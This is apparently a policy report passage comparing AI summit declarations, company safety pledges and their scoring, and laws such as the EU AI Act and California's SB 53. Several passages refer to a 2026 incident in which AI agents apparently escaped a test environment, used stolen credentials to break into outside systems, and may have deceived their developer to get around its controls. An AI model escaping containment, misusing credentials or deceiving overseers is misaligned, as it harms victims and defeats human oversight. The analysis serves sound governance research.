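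Such standards could solve the laundry's first problem. If agents carried a verifiable identity, the laundry's computer could check which company each agent belonged to and block any it could not identify. Companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the standards, because unidentified agents would lose access to customers and suppliers. The standards would do less against agents that use stolen passwords to pose as people, and the agents in July also used stolen credentials.

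The AI Act, which is binding, already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". In July, HSF Kramer was unsure whether the break-in qualified as a serious incident, because that depended on its consequences. By October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) had concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, and they reported that OpenAI had told the AI Office. This is a better result than any declaration produced, but the law may not have been OpenAI's main reason for reporting, since it had also disclosed the incident publicly.

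Bastians and Herbosch warn that the law may not require companies to report future incidents. For example, an agent that escapes but does no damage might fall outside the definition, even though other developers could learn a great deal from it. The duty to report had applied since 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* notes that the European Commission could investigate and impose fines only from August 2026, days after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web reported that the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people. It could seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

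Few other governments had such a rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California has since passed its own law. In the United States, the legal scholars Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena used the break-in to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

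A wider survey suggests that most countries are at an early stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. The report was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Fewer than 30% of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment, and the share was similarly low for reporting incidents and near misses. The survey covers frontier AI as a whole, so it may not have counted rules that some of these countries have for agents in particular industries.

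Qiao and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility according to who controls the model, its permissions and its use. In the laundry example, the developer would be responsible for the model's general behaviour, the software firm for the tools it gave the agent, and the hotel for its instructions. This is a sensible starting point, but the laundry would still have to pursue three companies. Governments solved a similar problem for oil spills in a 1969 treaty, which makes the ship's owner liable to the victims even if others contributed to the accident. They could likewise choose one company to compensate anyone an agent harms, and let it recover the money from the others.

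### Explanations for the gap

Timing explains part of the omission. When governments met at Bletchley in 2023, most people knew AI as a program that answered questions, and few companies trusted it to act for them. But timing is unlikely to be the main reason, because the wording became less specific as the use of agents spread. Ministers mentioned agentic capabilities in 2024, but the signatories in Paris and New Delhi left them out.

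The hosts of the New Delhi summit knew about AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one of the report's forewords, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned "agentic models" and called attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the summit's declaration included neither subject.

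The lack of a settled definition of an agent is a better reason to leave out detailed rules than to leave out agents altogether. It is hard to say when a program with a few automatic steps becomes an agent, and a rule on approval would have to specify that point. But governments have signed many statements about "trustworthy" AI without agreeing on what makes a system trustworthy, and the Seoul ministers used "agentic" without defining it. The one-sentence definition of an agent by Qiao and colleagues would have been good enough for a declaration.

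Liability is mainly a matter for national law, and the Paris Call treated it that way by referring to "legal frameworks". A summit declaration could not have changed the Computer Misuse Act, but governments could have promised to review their own laws by a certain date. National law also does not explain why the declarations leave questions about notification unanswered, since a ministry can publish a telephone number for reporting incidents without any change to liability rules.

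Resistance from major states could partly explain why the declarations say so little about agents. The United States rejected global governance of AI at New Delhi and again at the UN, and India wanted as many signatures as possible. But the American government was starting its own work on agent standards at the same time, so it evidently did not object to all rules for agents. It had also endorsed the Seoul ministers' passage in 2024, under a different president. The United States signed neither the Paris Statement nor the Paris Call, so its objections cannot fully explain why the first has nothing on agents and the second has only a few partial answers.

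The hosts' priorities best explain when governments named the risk. The wording was strongest when safety was a main theme, disappeared when France and India turned to investment and access, and returned within about two months of the break-in. But these priorities do not explain why governments answered so few practical questions even in 2024 and autumn 2026, when they were paying attention. The more likely reason is that duties are hard to agree on, a difficulty that affects every subject in these declarations.

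### Should declarations mention agents at all?

There is a good argument for keeping declarations technology-neutral, so that the duties they set out aren't tied to a particular kind of system. Terms in AI change quickly, and a text about "agents" might look dated by the next summit. A company could also avoid a rule for agents by calling its product an assistant. If governments instead required anyone who runs a powerful AI system to be able to stop it, the duty would cover today's agents and whatever replaces them.

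The law on data breaches supports this view. European legislators wrote the 72-hour rule before anyone worried about autonomous agents, and it applied to agents unchanged because it defines a breach by what happens to the data. The Computer Misuse Act doesn't mention any particular technology either, but its drafters assumed that a person would decide to break in. Neutral wording works well for agents only when it doesn't tacitly assume a human attacker.

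In their next declaration, governments could promise to make developers report any system that gets out of a test environment, whether or not it causes damage. This rule would cover agents without needing to mention them. It would have applied to OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face, provided that OpenAI had noticed them leaving.

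## Company safety commitments made at the summits, and whether they were kept

AI companies made their first summit promise at Bletchley, where four leading developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A month later in Seoul, companies made much more detailed written promises.

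Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The eight Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, groups the commitments under three outcomes. The first five commitments are about managing risk, the sixth is about accountability inside the company, and the last two are about openness.

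| | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| 2 | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check whether its models have crossed them |
| 3 | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds |
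| 4 | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all |
| 5 | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 6 | Assign responsibilities and enough resources within the company |
| 7 | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information |
| 8 | Explain how outsiders, such as governments and researchers, take part in assessing risks, if they do |

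The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Each framework was meant to show how the company would meet the other commitments.

In the fourth and most demanding commitment, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They made no exception for a company whose competitors go ahead.

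These pledges are more specific than any of the governments' declarations. Each company is responsible for its own conduct, and anyone can check whether it published a framework by the deadline. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it could set unsafe ones and still keep its pledge. Nobody has the job of checking the results, and a company that breaks its pledge faces no penalty.

### How many companies published a framework

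Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a frontier AI safety policy by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Zhang and colleagues also counted twelve in December 2025, so the eight companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had still not published a policy.

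Counts of the missing frameworks vary between six and eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. METR separately describes IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues also count these two as failures, for a total of eight. Eight is the better count because the companies had promised a framework for severe risks from frontier models.

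The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only seven of the signatories. It was published in July and used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai still had none, more than a year after the deadline. For the other six companies without a framework, the latest count is from December 2025.

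Three of the eight companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese. Chinese rules already require security assessments before a company releases a public AI service, which may make a separate framework seem unnecessary. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules mainly cover content and ordinary security, and address catastrophic risks much less. The other five companies are in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so Chinese regulation cannot be the main explanation.

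Some of the eight could argue that they do not build frontier models. This would be reasonable for a company that mostly adapts other firms' models, although its decision to sign would then be odd. Z.ai and Mistral cannot easily make this argument, because the institute chose companies mainly for their highly capable models, though it also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

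### What reviewers found in the frameworks

A company could keep its promise to publish a framework with a document that contained very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. "We may consider" received less credit than "we will." The paper then combined the scores into a weighted average.

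Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. It is more useful to compare each company with what AI companies have already achieved. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

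The frameworks were strongest on the procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is too much, for example by accepting no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model would help cause 1,000 deaths. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

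The researchers judged only what companies had written, so a careful company with a short policy might score worse than a careless one with a long policy. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with some caution.

xAI's framework shows how little a threshold may mean when a company can rewrite it. An early draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released a model, Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its skill at cyberattacks. A month later, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds. The draft was not yet company policy, so xAI did not strictly break a rule. However, Stelling and colleagues also note that it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and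 its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

The Future of Life Institute instead had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and some of the reviewers are well known for their concern about it, so the grades may be stricter than other experts would give. The two assessments also overlap, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading.

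| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Framework by June 2026 | Stelling and colleagues' score | Institute's grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not scored | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not scored | D- |
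| Mistral | Yes | No | Not scored | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | F |

Signing made no visible difference to the grades of companies without a framework. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, both received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F.

The reviewers found the leading companies' frameworks fuller than before, but complained that thresholds were rarely numerical and that it was often unclear who could stop a release. At OpenAI, for example, the company's leaders can override the recommendations of a group of safety advisers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of one model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The reviewers criticised this in an assessment based on evidence from before the July break-in.

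### Anthropic's threshold for weapons

Anthropic offers the clearest example of a framework in use, from threshold to decision. The company published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, which now tracks these policies, helped develop it.

One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to apply stricter protections, known as ASL-3. These made it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or jailbreak it (trick it into answering requests it should refuse).

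In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply this rule to a new model, Claude Opus 4. One of its tests compared how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model's help. The company's test results did not clearly show that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not clearly rule it out, so it released the model with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

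This is good evidence that a framework can affect a company's behaviour. Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for more protection, despite some disadvantage to itself, and no regulator had told it to. But outsiders could not repeat the judgement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic had not published how it defined its thresholds for these weapons. The company said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. This secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed list of the hardest steps in making a weapon could help someone make one.

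Google reported a similar warning in 2025, when it said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Google sets such alerts below the level it considers critical, so that it has time to prepare safeguards.

Neither case tested the most demanding Seoul promise, because both companies believed they could release their models safely. Anthropic weakened its version of this promise in February 2026, before any model had publicly tested it. The third version of its policy, adopted that month, no longer commits the company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic now says it will consider a pause, taking into account what its competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also turned several of its own obligations into recommendations for the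 whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and that the dangerous technology may arrive almost as soon anyway. A similar collective action problem discourages governments from making strict agreements. Anthropic's argument is serious, but it was just as true in 2024, when the company signed the Seoul pledge.

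Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger might build up so gradually that no single step would cause alarm. One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's framework is still the most detailed of those the institute graded, and it includes commitments to outside review. But it changes so often that it is hard to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and another four between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 has since followed. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies need to record and justify such changes, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

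Whether Anthropic has broken the Seoul commitment is debatable. A promise only to consider a pause is weaker than an agreement not to develop an unsafe model at all, but Anthropic could still refuse to develop such a model and so keep its word. It could also raise its thresholds, which would make a model that once seemed intolerable acceptable under its own rules.

### Pledges that depend on competitors

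The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor is less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative.

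Rules based on competitors' behaviour can let risk grow even if every company follows them. Suppose a company may release any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. If companies keep releasing models at this limit, the tenth will be 63% more dangerous than the original, although no company has broken the rule. A fixed threshold would eventually have stopped this. Stelling and colleagues warn that several real frameworks measure risk relative to competitors in a way that could let standards decline across companies.

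Companies still show some restraint. The institute's report mentions models that companies considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, including Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

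Only governments could realistically arrange such a pause, because companies cannot inspect each other's computers and an agreement between rivals to stop work might break competition law. But the shared thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul have not appeared, and the companies' shutdown promise in the Paris Call comes with no condition that would trigger it.

### Did the Seoul summit cause any of this?

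Three companies already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed days before the meeting. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that the summit commitments drew on what these companies were already doing.

The Bletchley summit also deserves some credit. Before the meeting, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and researchers at Cambridge scored the answers. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Meta 48%, with low marks for securing its models and preventing their misuse. Another company had not yet published a policy on what it would do as its models became more capable.

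The timing suggests that the Seoul summit led more companies to publish frameworks. The number of companies with one rose from three to twelve in the ten months after the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025, and since all twelve existed by March, at least seven appeared in the first three months of that year. The companies' deadline was the Paris summit on 10 February. Without that deadline, so many unrelated companies would be unlikely to publish similar documents within a few weeks.

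Lawmakers may also have added to the pressure, since companies could see the European rules coming. But this does not explain why publication clustered around the Paris summit. The EU finished its code of practice in July 2025 and California passed its law on frameworks that September, both after the rush.

In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit scored 29% on average, compared with 16% for the nine that published later. Google DeepMind, one of the three, scored only 20%, below the later adopters G42 and Meta. The early companies also had more time to revise their policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have written stronger ones whenever they started. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a summit deadline makes companies write worse policies.

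The later frameworks seem to follow the Seoul model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they generally describe tests for dangerous capabilities, protections against theft and misuse, and conditions for halting work, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's differ in some respects. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously because it considers the research too immature. A company with this view could meet the Seoul deadline without preparing for the kind of danger that ministers described the day after the commitments were made.

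The Seoul summit probably caused most of the nine later companies to write down a policy sooner than they otherwise would have. It is much harder to show that the summit made their models safer. The best example of a threshold affecting a release comes from Anthropic, which had its policy before Seoul. The later companies' frameworks might describe new precautions or only existing practices. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the work was in progress. The institute could not verify such claims.

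### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, before the first summit, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

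*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting employees who might steal its model weights. The researchers searched each of the 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024. For each question, a company received one point if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked, and zero otherwise.

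OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

Except for the pledge on public reporting, companies had not agreed to publish proof, so a zero could mean either that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed its work. The scores therefore do not show that companies broke almost half of their promises. Secrecy is especially reasonable for model weights, since details of how a company protects them could help thieves. Some of the companies also hardly develop models of their own and had few weights to protect.

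The study is therefore better evidence about the design of the pledges than about the companies' honesty. Wang and colleagues recommend three changes. Each commitment should specify what evidence would show that a company has kept it. Governments should write separate commitments for different kinds of companies, so that a firm that only uses other developers' models doesn't have to promise to protect those models. Companies should publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

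The Seoul commitments meet the first recommendation better than the White House pledges do, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. They do less well on the second, because the same eight commitments apply to OpenAI and Samsung, which may be why Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices. On the third, the companies promised to be open about their progress but set no deadline for reporting on it beyond the one for the framework itself.

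### The New Delhi commitments

Companies made promises on very different subjects at the New Delhi summit. On 19 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), Nolan reported that leading international developers endorsed them alongside Indian companies, including Sarvam and Soket.

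The first pledge is to share information on how people use AI. In LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, the minister says that companies will provide "anonymised and aggregated insights", meaning general patterns that do not identify individual users. Governments could use these to inform jobs policy, for example by seeing which tasks office workers in Mumbai give to chatbots.

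In the second pledge, companies promised to test their models in more languages and local settings. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw called this especially important for developing countries. A medical chatbot that gives good advice in English may misunderstand a farmer who describes his symptoms in Marathi, and a developer that tests only in English would miss this.

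| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Economic effects of AI and its performance across languages |
| What companies produce | A safety framework | Usage insights and multilingual tests |
| Effect on an unsafe model | In the extreme, the company must not develop or deploy it | None |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the framework exists and what it says | Whether a company has published insights or test results |
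| What remains open to dispute | Whether the thresholds are strict enough | How much data or testing is enough |

The change fits the broader shift Brookings saw in New Delhi, from safety towards the spread and use of AI. It also made the pledges much easier to keep. Following the Seoul commitments might mean cancelling a valuable product, while the New Delhi commitments require companies to publish some statistics and run more tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their chatbots, so the first pledge may require little new work from them.

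Vague wording could make the pledges even easier to keep. One company might publish detailed monthly figures for each industry and Indian state, and another a single chart showing that many people ask for help with writing. Both could say they had provided insights. A list of the figures governments need would make the companies' disclosures easier to compare.

The second pledge could also help with safety, although the hosts presented it mainly as a matter of inclusion. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English might agree when asked in Tamil. Developers who test in many languages could find such gaps before release, provided they check that the model refuses dangerous requests as well as that it gives useful answers.

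## Which summit commitments became law

Four laws adopted since the Bletchley summit require AI developers to do some of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul. They are the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | When the duties start | Who enforces them | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover |
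| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The AI Act states its duties for these models briefly, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable models who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

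South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, seven months after the country hosted the Seoul summit. Companies whose systems took very large amounts of computing power to train must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and prepare for safety incidents. The maximum fine is tiny for such companies, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

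### From pledges to duties

The table compares four duties with the closest wording from the summits and the Paris Call. The California column follows the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text Governor Gavin Newsom signed.

| Duty | Summit or declaration | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Seoul: companies agreed to publish one before the Paris summit | Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and review it every year | Developers write one before putting a model on the market and give it to the AI Office |
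| Set thresholds | Seoul: companies set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" without safeguards | The framework describes thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" | The framework defines levels of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached |
| Report incidents | Seoul: leaders listed monitoring incidents among the steps they "may" take | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; under the code, two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
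| Protect whistleblowers | Seoul: nothing. Paris Call: governments offer secure channels | No retaliation against safety staff; large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel | The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

The eight commitments that companies made in Seoul included frameworks and thresholds, but not incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. California law protected whistleblowers more than a year before governments promised to protect them in the Paris Call.

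SB 53 settles most of the six questions that the declarations leave open. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can sue them if they miss a deadline, mislead the public about their framework or fail to follow it. For example, if a company promised in its framework to have outsiders test every new model for help with biological weapons, it would break the law by skipping the test to release a model sooner.

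SB 53 still lets each company choose its own thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't set a capability level at which a developer must stop. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore doesn't prevent changes like Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment in February 2026.

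SB 53 has no equivalent to the most demanding Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. The EU code comes closer, because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

Legislators also narrowed California's duty to report incidents. In July 2025 the bill still covered loss of control that damaged property, but the final law covers it only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI would still have had to report the break-in if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but whether they did is debatable.

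The fines shrank as well. In California, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed limited them to $3 million. Under the AI Act, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is unlikely to deter a company of that size, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

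The EU and California also differ in who can read the disclosures. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, points out that European disclosures go privately to a government agency. California's are less detailed but public.

### How to judge a summit's influence

A law that resembles a summit pledge did not necessarily come from it. Four kinds of evidence can help.

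A pledge cannot have inspired a law that legislators had already written. It may have inspired a later law, but that law could also have other origins.

Shared wording is better evidence that a law drew on a summit commitment when the wording is unusual. Suppose a restaurant association pledges to keep food at 4.7 °C or below, and the city then adopts the same limit. The city probably copied the pledge. If both had chosen 5 °C, they might have taken the figure from the same food safety manual.

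Legislators sometimes cite their sources in a bill, an official analysis or a speech. These citations are usually the most direct evidence of where a law's ideas came from, although politicians may cite a respectable source they hardly used or borrow from one they never mention.

The most important question is whether the law would have passed without the summit. If a similar bill was already on its way, the summit may have changed little. The answer is always a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

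### Did the Seoul commitments lead to SB 53?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, sixteen months after companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments could have influenced the law. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Seoul. In its final form, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators amended the bill several times after Seoul, so they could have borrowed details from the commitments, but not the basic idea of regulating frontier models.

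Six of the eight Seoul commitments have a recognisable counterpart in SB 53: assessing risks, setting thresholds, applying safeguards, assigning responsibility within the company, informing the public and involving outsiders. The seventh, on what a company does when a model reaches a threshold, has only a partial counterpart because the law doesn't require the company to stop. The eighth, to keep investing in safety, has no counterpart.

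This overlap would be stronger evidence that SB 53 drew on the Seoul commitments if it had been there from the start. The 8 July 2025 version of the bill required developers to describe their tests and safeguards but not their thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments. Someone drafting the bill from the Seoul text would very likely have included them.

Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding thresholds. Its analysis, *CalCompute* (2025), supported the change with passages from documents that Google and OpenAI had published about their own models. The committee found these passages in a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. It also cited an Anthropic proposal in suggesting a revenue limit to spare smaller companies. The thresholds therefore came from company practice, and Google and OpenAI had adopted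 their frameworks before the Seoul summit.

In the law's findings, the California Legislature credits major developers with having "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but says that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, used almost the same words. Neither named a summit. All four companies had signed both the White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments, so "voluntary commitments" could refer to either or both.

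The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more specific in September, writing that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The Working Group report is the one by Newsom's experts. The committee did not mention the Seoul commitments, but it based its account of the risks on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit. It quoted that report's warning that governments may act too early on weak evidence or wait until it is too late. The committee's use of the report is the clearest trace of the summits in the history of SB 53.

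California would probably have passed a similar law without the Seoul summit. Newsom had written in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and he asked the experts for a better approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Anthropic supported the bill because it would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed.

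The summit may still have made the law easier to pass. More companies had frameworks after Seoul, so legislators could more plausibly call the frameworks an industry best practice. The business groups that wanted further amendments objected to the focus on large companies, the reporting deadlines, the size of the fines and the risk to trade secrets, but not to the basic idea of a published framework. That is consistent with some influence from Seoul, but the largest developers might have accepted the idea anyway.

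### Did the summits only record what was already happening?

Sceptics can argue that companies invented safety frameworks, domestic politicians turned them into law, and the summits merely recorded the process. The history of SB 53 mostly supports this argument. Zhang and colleagues also credit the companies' frameworks, rather than the summits, with informing the rules in the EU, California and New York.

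New York's law adds little evidence about whether the Seoul commitments influenced legislation. Its text is nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, so any resemblance to the commitments probably came through that law.

The AI Act is even weaker evidence of summit influence. EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies signed the Seoul commitments, so its requirements to assess risks and report incidents cannot have come from those commitments.

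The EU's code of practice is a better candidate, since Velasco and colleagues said it built on the early summits' commitments. It was finished fourteen months after Seoul, and thresholds are central to it too. But the code had to explain duties already in the AI Act, so it would have needed some system for assessing risk anyway. The Seoul commitments probably affected the form of that system more than the decision to have one.

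South Korea's law came soon after it hosted a summit, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the summit contributed to the law. The summit might have made AI safety more prominent there. However, Korean legislators had already been working on AI bills for years, and a government that cares enough about AI to host a summit may also be more likely to legislate.

### Where no such law followed

Britain hosted the first summit and helped to run the second, but by July 2025 it had not regulated the development of frontier models. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the government elected in 2024 promised such regulation and then delayed it. They recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. In their November 2026 survey, Qiao and colleagues mention AI laws in the EU, Japan and South Korea, but for Britain they mention only the AI Security Institute's tests and published research.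 This suggests that Britain still had no such law. A London developer that sells its models in the EU must therefore answer to the EU's AI Office, while the British government relies largely on voluntary cooperation.

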